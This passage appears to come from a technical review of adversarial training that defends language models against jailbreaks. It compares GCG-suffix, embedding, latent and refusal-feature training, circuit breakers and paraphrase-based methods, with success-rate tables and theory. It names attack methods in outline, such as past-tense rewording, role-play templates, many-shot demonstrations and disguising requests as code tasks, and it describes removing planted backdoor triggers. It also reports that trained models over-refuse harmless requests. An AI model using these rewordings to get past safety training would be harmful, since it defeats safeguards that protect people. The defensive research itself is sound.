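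GCG also searched longer suffixes less thoroughly during training. With 150 search steps per suffix, it could revise each position 30 times at length 5 but only three times at length 50, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

### Other suffix attacks

Training used only GCG. The four other suffix attacks search in different ways: BEAST builds a suffix token by token, AmpleGCG uses a model trained to generate suffixes, Zhu's AutoDAN looks for readable suffixes, and GCQ relies on queries to the target model.

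Against BEAST, the correlation was 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 on Llama-3-8B, where it was not statistically significant. Against GCQ, it was about 0.7 on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but zero on Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues suggest that training with a single attack may not generalise well to unfamiliar ones, and that developers may need to train with several. They add that the attack success rate stayed at or below 50% even on models with no correlation.

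The correlation also disappeared on most models for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN (it was −0.24 for AmpleGCG on Qwen2.5-7B and −0.12 for AutoDAN on Llama-3-8B). Their explanation this time is that training had pushed most success rates to nearly zero. This is convincing, since a correlation can only be detected if success rates vary. It also means that these two attacks provide almost no evidence for or against the length rule.

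A model trained on longer suffixes can be less robust. The Mistral-7B copy trained at length 30 was more vulnerable to BEAST than the copy trained at length 20 at all eight attack lengths. At 80 tokens, BEAST succeeded 22% of the time against the length-30 copy and 8% against the length-20 copy. Against GCG at 80 tokens and above, the length-30 copy did better. Training on longer suffixes may have fitted the model more closely to GCG and left it less protected against BEAST, but with only one pair of training runs, the difference could also be chance.

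Both copies resisted BEAST better at all eight lengths than a version of Mistral-7B protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal representations. BEAST succeeded against that version 19% to 27% of the time. On Llama-3-8B, the two defences performed about equally. The comparison used publicly released Circuit Breakers models, so the two defences differed in training data as well as method.

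Fu and colleagues also trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with BEAST instead of GCG. The correlation was significant for both test attacks on both models, and reached 0.91 and 0.88 when they attacked with GCG. Training on 30-token BEAST suffixes reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to around 20%. The relationship with length is therefore not limited to GCG training, and it sometimes holds for an attack that was not used in training.

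### Attacks without a suffix

Two further attacks use no suffix. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request over several rounds, and DeepInception places the request inside a fixed role-play prompt. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, on two models trained with GCG suffixes of each length, where a length of zero means no adversarial training.

| Attack and model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
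|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suffix training gives some protection against PAIR, but the length of the suffix makes little difference. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate fell by at most 42 points, and training on the shortest suffixes achieved 31 of those. Suffixes longer than 20 brought no further gain, and at length 50 the rate was back up to 55%. With 100 requests, the difference between 42% and 55% is a little under two standard errors, which is too small to establish that training on longer suffixes did harm but makes a large benefit unlikely.

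This is partial overfitting to an attack distribution. Training on longer suffixes gives the model harder examples of unreadable text, whereas PAIR generates readable prose. Defending against a wider range of attacks seems to require more varied training prompts, which the distributional adversarial training proposed by Hu and colleagues is meant to provide.

DeepInception is harder to explain, because suffix training reduced its success rate to zero even though the training data contained no role-play prompts. Fu and colleagues conclude only that suffix attacks and other attacks may work through different mechanisms, which does not explain why the results for PAIR and DeepInception differ. A plausible reason is that DeepInception uses the same template every time, so a model that learns to refuse the template refuses every request inside it, whereas PAIR can try another wording after a refusal.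 A success rate of zero for one fixed template does not show that the model is protected against role-play attacks in general.

### Training time and usefulness

The practical argument for short suffixes is cost. Fu and colleagues give the training time in hours for each suffix length:

| Model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
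| Mistral-7B | 8.9 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.9 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 16.4 | 18.4 |

Training on 50-token suffixes took about 50% to 60% longer than training on 20-token suffixes. Training time grows roughly linearly with suffix length, by 14 minutes per extra token on Vicuna-7B. GCG takes 150 steps at every length, but each step is slower when the suffix is longer. If this trend continued, training Vicuna-7B on 120-token suffixes would take about 36 hours, compared with 14 hours on 20-token suffixes.

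Shortening the suffixes saves a useful but modest amount of computation, and most of the computation remains even with very short suffixes. Fu and Wang cite the computation adversarial training requires as the motive for continuous adversarial training, which avoids the search over words.

The results above concern attacks of at most 120 tokens. *LongSafety* (2025) presents a dataset of 17,000 safety-training examples for models that accept long inputs. The examples average 40,900 tokens, about 340 times the length of those attacks. *LongSafety* concludes that alignment on short safety data is not the same as safety in long contexts. This does not contradict the square-root rule, because the examples are long tasks rather than optimised suffixes.

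Adversarial training made the models somewhat less useful. Fu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare the trained models' answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and adjusted the result for answer length. The trained models won close to or more than 50% of the comparisons, so Fu and colleagues conclude that they are about as useful as Davinci003. Davinci003 is a weak baseline for a model such as Qwen2.5-7B, and the loss relative to the same model before training matters more. The comparison also uses general instructions, so it may not detect a tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found this tendency in the HarmBench model.

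### Search effort and model size

Earlier work at FAR AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, kept the suffix at ten tokens and varied other things. In July 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues turned Pythia models, which are open language models in many sizes, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam (*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*). An attack succeeded if it made a classifier change a correct answer. They started training with 2,000 clean examples and added 200 attacked ones each round.

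Training against ten steps of GCG gave partial protection against 30 steps, which search more thoroughly for a suffix of the same length, whereas undefended classifiers failed almost every time. Howe and colleagues then trained on suffixes of randomly chosen tokens and tested with GCG. On the spam task, the attack's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds in models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds in smaller models. They took this to suggest that protection might carry over between attacks once a model is large enough, but were not certain it would outside their setting.

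Random and GCG suffixes both append ten tokens of mostly meaningless text to an otherwise normal input, so this transfer is between similar attacks. Vicuna-7B is about 70 times as large as the 100-million-parameter threshold, and its result with PAIR suggests that size alone does not ensure transfer to attacks written in prose. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, though, because a spam classifier has only two possible answers.

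The expanded version of the study, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025, covers more attacks and a second family of models, Qwen2.5, with up to 14 billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that larger models often, though not always, generalise better to a new kind of attack. Larger models also needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, but their training required more computation overall because each example takes more computation to process.

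Howe and colleagues found that more search steps smoothly raised the attack success rate, even against adversarially trained models and with suffix length fixed. The low GCG success rates that Fu and colleagues report therefore apply to a search of 500 steps, and an attacker with more computation could probably exceed them without a longer suffix. Howe and colleagues also found that if attacker and defender both double their computation, the attacker gains at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that sufficiently large adversarially trained models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

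## Training against perturbations inside the model

Training on GCG suffixes is slow and shows the model only the kind of text that GCG produces. In 2024, several groups tried to avoid both problems by searching over the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of its words. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and its layers then turn the embeddings into activations. An algorithm can adjust these numbers gradually by following the gradient, so it needs a few steps where GCG needs hundreds. The altered numbers do not correspond to any particular string, and the groups hoped that a model trained to withstand them would also withstand many kinds of jailbreak.

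### Continuous adversarial training

Researchers had already perturbed embeddings when training older models such as BERT. Xhonneux and colleagues adapted the idea to defend against jailbreaks and called it continuous adversarial training.

Take a harmful request $x$ of $n$ tokens, with embeddings $\mathcal E(x)$. The attacker may add a vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding, as long as no vector is longer than a radius $\epsilon$. Each step of the search moves the vectors in the direction that makes the harmful answer $y$ more probable:

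$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y\mid \mathcal E(x)+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After ten steps, the training algorithm updates the model on the perturbed request. In the notation of Fu and Wang, the whole objective is

$$\min_\theta\Big\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D^{(h)}}\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid \mathcal E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(y\mid \mathcal E(x)+\delta^{*})}-\mathbb{E}_{D^{(u)}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big\}$$

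Here $\delta^{*}$ is the perturbation that the search found, and $\tilde y$ is a refusal. The first term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards the model for preferring the refusal to the harmful answer despite the perturbation. The second term is the usual utility loss.

The penalty on the harmful answer is harsher than the one Mazeika and colleagues used. Under their $\log(1-p)$ penalty, cutting the probability of the harmful answer from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.04. Under the ratio above, the same cut lowers the loss by 1.6 (before weighting), and further cuts lower it without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cap both the reward and the penalty at set values. They also tried the $\log(1-p)$ penalty, but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

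This training takes far less computation than the GCG-based training in HarmBench. Each adversarial example takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes in HarmBench. On the same type of GPU, updating Mistral-7B on one batch took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

This training would not obviously help against real text, because its attack never produces a prompt that someone could type. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around one word's embedding is unlikely to contain the embedding of any other word.

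The protection carried over anyway. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training, compared with 40% against HarmBench's GCG-trained version. PAIR still worked often on Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. A variant called CAPO drops the utility data and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. On Phi-3-mini, it blocked all GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks. However, each test used only 40 requests, so finding no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

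As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with the same loss but no perturbations, and this did not make it more robust. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the continuous attack, which needs less compute, could replace GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what the standard test gives for this correlation with four data points, which are too few to support a general claim well.

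The perturbations did not protect against every rewording. Most requests in the training data are commands, and the trained models sometimes refused a harmful request phrased as a command but answered it when it began with "Could you please". A polite version of a request has different tokens in different positions, and a search that only nudges the existing tokens does not cover it. Long prompts differ from the training prompts in the same way, but to a greater degree.

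### Perturbing deeper layers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the perturbation into the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. On Llama-2-7B, they perturbed the embeddings as well as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer. They searched for perturbations that made a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely, changing activations only at the prompt's token positions. Deeper layers represent more abstract features than individual words, so one perturbation there might represent many different prompts that have the same effect.

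Their backdoor experiments test this idea well. They took models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared, and tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger. With the trigger present, one model initially scored −10.1 on a scoring system for safe answers. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −4.3, and adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.5. Latent training therefore changed the model's response to a trigger that was absent from this training, although the trigger was short.

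Refusal-feature adversarial training leaves out the search altogether. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, start from earlier evidence that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. They estimate this direction at each layer $l$ as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

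$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h^{(l)}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h^{(l)}(x)$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ holds the activations at the last token of the request. During training they remove this refusal feature from some of the harmful requests and still require the model to refuse. The model has to learn to recognise harm from other evidence. Because the activations change as training proceeds, they estimate the feature again every four steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

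The method should generalise if different jailbreaks all work by suppressing this feature. Yu and colleagues found that four quite different attacks, including GCG and PAIR, moved activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When they reset the feature to its average value on unattacked harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. They also compared the feature with 99 random directions, and it was close to the most damaging when taken from the last few layers. This is weaker evidence that removing the feature approximates the worst case, since 99 random directions cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

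Circuit breakers act on harmful content rather than on the attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful text no longer resemble the original model's, while its representations of harmless text stay the same. The training does not search for a perturbation. The method is meant to generalise because a harmful answer is much the same whichever jailbreak led to it, and it can interrupt an answer that has already begun. The training data still influence which kinds of harmful input trigger it. The loss also includes a term that preserves ordinary refusals, without which the model was more robust but less capable.

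Yu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last attack removes the refusal feature directly, which requires access to the model's activations.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| GCG suffixes, as in HarmBench | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Continuous | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
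| Latent | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| Refusal-feature | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

Latent training did best against GCG, and refusal-feature training did best against PAIR. Refusal-feature training's advantage on the last attack is unsurprising because it had trained on nearly the same intervention. Yu and colleagues used a latent-trained model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, so its training data also differed from that of the other models.

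After refusal-feature training, some GCG suffixes still succeeded by getting the model to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues think this happened because they calculated the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied text for this.

### A theory of embedding perturbations

None of these experiments explains why shifting embeddings should protect a model against actual words. Fu and Wang studied this question with the regression problem that Fu and colleagues had used for suffix length. They added a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$, which multiplies each input $x_i$ before the attention layer. During training, the attacker shifts all $N$ embedded examples by up to $\epsilon$ each. At test time, it shifts the original inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. This imitates training a model against shifted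 embeddings and then attacking it with words.

As before, they replace the true loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. The model's prediction again depends on a single matrix that weights the examples:

$$A_* = (W^E)^\top\Big(W^E\,\Gamma_N\Lambda\,(W^E)^\top+\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,I\Big)^{-1}W^E\Lambda$$

where $\Gamma_N$ accounts for having only $N$ examples. If $W^E$ is the identity matrix, this is the earlier formula for suffix training with one difference. The attack term there contained the square of the share of the context that the attacker had perturbed, and here that share is 1. Continuous training is thus equivalent, in this simple model, to training on a suffix that fills the whole prompt.

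The robust risk then satisfies

$$\mathcal R \le \mathcal O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W^E$, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the bound. Fu and Wang offer this as an explanation of why continuous training works.

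An example that is not from the paper shows how the singular values affect the fraction. Suppose there are two of them, both equal to 1, and $\epsilon=1$. Without its first bracket, the fraction is $2/(1+1)=1$. If the values are 1.5 and 0.5 instead, their average is unchanged but the fraction rises to $5.125/1.0625\approx4.8$, because the large value increases the numerator and the small one reduces the denominator. Doubling $\epsilon$ lowers the two fractions to about 0.12 and 0.32.

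The bound has the same weakness as the earlier theory: it can fall simply because $A_*$ shrinks and the model stops using its examples.

The dependence on $M$ also needs a correction. In the proof, the attack's effect is the product of the total size of the attacked labels and the total size of the shifts. Each grows in proportion to $M$, but the printed calculation keeps only one factor of $M$. Restoring the other changes $M\rho^2/N^2$ to $M^2\rho^2/N^2$, in line with the earlier theory. The conclusion about $\epsilon$ still holds, but the bound's implications for length change. If the attacker always controls half of the prompt, the corrected term stays constant as the prompt gets longer, whereas the printed term shrinks, which would suggest that longer prompts are safer.

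### The singular-value regulariser

Fu and Wang turned the observation about singular values into a change to the training objective. They add a penalty on the spread of the singular values of the language model's embedding matrix:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{continuous}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their average and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. This discourages singular values that are far apart, but it does not penalise a matrix whose values are all large. In the experiments the average moved by less than 2%.

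They trained six models with and without the penalty. Each training run had 60 updates on batches of 64 examples, eight of which were harmful requests. They then ran six attacks on 100 requests: GCG, BEAST, GCQ, Zhu's AutoDAN, DeepInception and PAIR. Each model answered each attacked prompt five times, and the success rate is the share of all answers that a judge marked as harmful. They measured usefulness by the win rate against Davinci003, as Fu and colleagues had done. The table averages the success rates over the six attacks. All figures are percentages.

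| Model | Attack success, original | Continuous | With penalty | Win rate, original | Continuous | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
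| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Plain continuous training made every model more robust, but it sometimes made performance much worse. Mistral-7B went from winning 91% of its comparisons to 16%. Fu and Wang had already relaxed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues used, because the original values damaged some models even more.

The penalty improved the balance between robustness and usefulness on some models. Vicuna-7B recovered most of its lost usefulness, although PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-2-7B became clearly more robust with almost no loss of usefulness, as GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty reduced usefulness by a further 16 points and did not improve the average attack success rate.

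Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better trade-off overall. Their comparison does not isolate its effect, because they also lowered $\alpha$, the weight of the adversarial term, from 0.5 in plain training to 0.1 in training with the penalty. Putting less weight on resisting attacks could by itself explain why Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B stayed more useful. It is less likely to explain the result for Llama-2-7B, which became more robust. A run with $\alpha=0.1$ and no penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Changing $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 made little consistent difference, which surprised Fu and Wang. They suspect that their optimiser rescales the gradients and cancels much of the change.

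The averages also understate how often a persistent attacker could succeed. With plain continuous training, 12.6% of Vicuna-7B's answers to GCG prompts were harmful, but 31% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in five tries.

The method is still faster than training on GCG suffixes. Training Vicuna-7B took 16 minutes without the penalty and 18 with it. Fu and colleagues needed nearly 14 hours to train the same model with 20-token GCG suffixes, although they made about twice as many updates and may have used different hardware.

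### Transfer to longer prompts

Continuous training perturbs every token of a training prompt, so in the regression theory no later attack can cover a larger share of the prompt than the training attack did. But the theory uses the same $N$ for training and testing, so the result does not cover a model that trained on short prompts and then receives a much longer one.

The language-model experiments start from short prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues and Fu and Wang trained on HarmBench requests, and Sheshadri and colleagues selected generated requests of intermediate length. Because the perturbation adds no tokens, the model is never trained to refuse a request surrounded by long text.

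The tests also do not vary length. Fu and Wang used 20-token suffixes in all their experiments. Yu and colleagues used only the HarmBench requests with shorter contexts, because running attacks such as GCG and PAIR on the rest would have taken too much compute. The role-play and rewriting attacks produce prompts longer than the original requests, but their success rates are not reported by length.

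Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to testing long inputs. They combined GCG with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with harmful demonstrations. On Llama-3-8B, the combined attack succeeded 16.5% of the time before further training, 3.3% after ordinary refusal training without perturbations, and 0% after training with embedding and latent perturbations. The perturbations can therefore account for only the last 3.3 percentage points of the reduction. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their judge sometimes marked failed attacks as successes, which makes differences this small hard to interpret. Their main results do not break down the success rate by number of demonstrations, so they do not show whether protection weakens as the prompt grows. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran an attack that uses examples in the prompt, but not as a test of length.

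Later work has continued to change the training objective rather than the prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest adversarial examples and leaves the continuous attack unchanged. It also cites the square-root result of Fu and colleagues as support for continuous adversarial training. However, Fu and colleagues trained on suffixes of real tokens in their language-model experiments, so those results do not show that training on embedding perturbations generalises to longer attacks.

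There is some reason to expect methods that act deeper in the model to transfer to long attacks. Removing the refusal feature has the same effect on training whether a short or a long prompt would have suppressed it, and circuit breakers target the harmful content itself. If long attacks work through the same internal changes as short ones, this training should help against both. But long attacks might work differently, for example by changing how the model represents the request.

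To claim that robustness transfers to long inputs, researchers would have to train a model on short prompts, then attack it with the same requests at several much greater lengths, using the same search effort per token. They would need to run a separate series of tests for suffixes, harmless padding and demonstrations. Comparing the model with a copy trained on long prompts would show how much protection the short-prompt training had failed to give. They would also need to test harmless prompts of the same lengths, because a model that refused every long prompt would otherwise look perfectly robust.

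## Tests on attacks absent from training, and wider training distributions

Short attacks can also fall outside the training distribution. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that many models refused a harmful request but answered when it was rephrased as a question about the past.

### Past-tense requests

They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a question about how people did it in the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any obtained a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives success rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

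| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| HarmBench's adversarially trained model | 23 | 98 | 94 |

A single rewording worked for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, so the 20 attempts explain only part of the increase. The results also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the HarmBench model's past-tense rate was 56% instead of 98%, still far above the 21% for direct requests.

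Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about the future. This does not explain the failures of the HarmBench model, which were almost equally frequent on both. Its training attacks all consisted of a request and a GCG suffix, so perhaps any fluent rewording was unlike the attacks it was trained on.

GPT-4o resisted GCG suffixes better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was more vulnerable to past-tense requests. According to the Llama-3 judge, GCG suffixes from another model succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of the time on GPT-4o, while past-tense requests succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. The input filter that came with OpenAI's o1 models also missed more past-tense requests, blocking 27% of them on average, compared with 78% of direct requests.

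Developers can easily train a model to resist requests reworded in the past tense once they know about the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the model refused 6% of harmless borderline requests instead of 3%. At 5% refusals, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests.

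All these models are now old, and later defences resisted past-tense rewording fairly well. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it succeeded 2% of the time against a model with latent adversarial training and 2% against another with circuit breakers. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the paper used a different judge. Both models were less resistant to an attack that disguises the request as a programming task, which succeeded 29% of the time against the first and 68.5% against the second.

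### Two sources of robust error

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the gap between the empirical and the population robust risk, $\mathcal R_{\text{emp}}$ and $\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}$. They distinguish this gap from a second source of error, a search that misses the worst perturbation of a training prompt. They describe this split in words, but it can also be written as an identity. Let $\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{emp}}$ be the average loss at the perturbations that the search actually finds. Then

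$$\mathcal R_{\text{pop}} = \hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{emp}} + \big(\mathcal R_{\text{emp}}-\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{emp}}\big) + \big(\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{emp}}\big)$$

where the first bracket is the search error and the second is the coverage error. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average loss in training is 0.2, that a perfect search would raise it to 0.3 on the same prompts, and that the average over all prompts is 1.5. A better search can then correct for only 0.1 of the 1.3 by which training underestimates the risk.

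Hu and colleagues call a jailbreak prompt model-specific if it exploits the quirks of one model and rarely works on others. Most GCG suffixes are of this kind. They call a prompt data-specific if harmful text would plausibly follow it in natural language, as with past-tense questions. Developers train different models on much the same text, so data-specific prompts tend to work on many of them.

Length is a matter of coverage too, because perturbing embeddings adds no tokens to a prompt.

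### Paraphrases combined with embedding perturbations

One way to improve coverage is to start the search from reworded requests. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, train on the set

$$\mathcal N(x)=\{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

where $R(x)$ contains paraphrases of the harmful request $x$, and $\delta$ is a perturbation of the embeddings, as in continuous adversarial training. The paraphrases come from an existing attack that uses 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the plain request, and the perturbation comes on top in both cases.

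They compared this with simpler mixtures on Llama3-8B. The fifth column gives the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks worked: the plain request, the persuasive paraphrases, GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks, and TAP, which rewrites requests much as PAIR does. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests, many of which sound harmful, and the last column gives the share that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

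| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Perturbations only | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Both, in separate batches | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

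Training on perturbations protected the model against GCG but not PAIR, and training on paraphrases did the reverse, as one would expect if the two reduce different errors. Training on perturbed paraphrases also did better than training on perturbations and paraphrases separately, but each attack figure comes from only 40 requests, so the difference between 37.5% and 25% is five requests.

The training attacks need to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance against the original Llama3-8B, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training mixture improved robustness but increased training time on one GPU from 1 hour 40 minutes to nearly 13 hours.

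PAIR and TAP were not used in training, but both reword requests, as the training paraphrases do. The low rates therefore show that robustness transfers between methods of rewording. This is useful, but narrower than the "universal robustness" for which Dékány and colleagues use the any-attack rate as a proxy.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues replace the fixed list of requests with prompts from a generator. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is not good at producing a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can hold a harmful answer fixed and fill in prompts that might have led to it.

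Their method, distributional adversarial training, has five steps:

1. For each of 100 behaviours from HarmBench's training set, take a response $y$ that complies with the harmful request.
2. Use LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion language model, to sample 1,000 prompts that fit this response.
3. Run each prompt on the model that is about to undergo training, score its answer with a judge, and keep the 16 prompts with the most harmful answers. This leaves 1,600 prompts.
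4. Apply continuous adversarial training to these prompts.
5. Penalise the model for changing its behaviour on ordinary conversations.

With $\tilde y$ for a refusal and $p^{\text{diff}}$ for the diffusion model, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p^{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

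The bracketed expression is the continuous adversarial training loss. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$ on a set of ordinary prompts $D_{\text{ret}}$. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. If the original model gave each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51.

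Hu and colleagues also changed the continuous attack in two ways, both in their own method and in the continuous training they compare it with. They removed the caps that Xhonneux and colleagues had placed on the loss, and they set the perturbation radius so high that only the number of search steps (20 for Llama, 40 for Qwen) limits the attack.

The unlimited radius weakens the reason for sampling varied prompts. Without a limit, a perturbation can turn any prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt with the same number of tokens, so a perfect search would find the same worst case whichever prompt it started from. The choice of prompts matters in practice because the search stops after a few steps, so its result depends on where it started.

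### The fidelity bound

A theorem connects the quality of the generator to the population robust risk. Suppose that the worst-case loss always lies between $-B$ and $B$, and that the generator's prompts resemble the real ones closely enough that

$$\mathbb E_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p^{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $q(\cdot\mid y)$ is the true distribution of prompts that lead to the harmful answer $y$, and $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the radius of a perturbation. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The theorem of Hu and colleagues then reads

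$$|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2B\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}$ is the robust risk on the generator's prompts. The proof is short. For a single answer $y$, replacing one distribution with the other moves a share TV of the probability from some prompts to others. Each unit of probability that moves can change the average loss by at most $2B$, the distance between the lowest and highest possible loss. Averaging over all harmful answers gives the result.

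With $B=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because two averages between −5 and 5 can never differ by more than 10.

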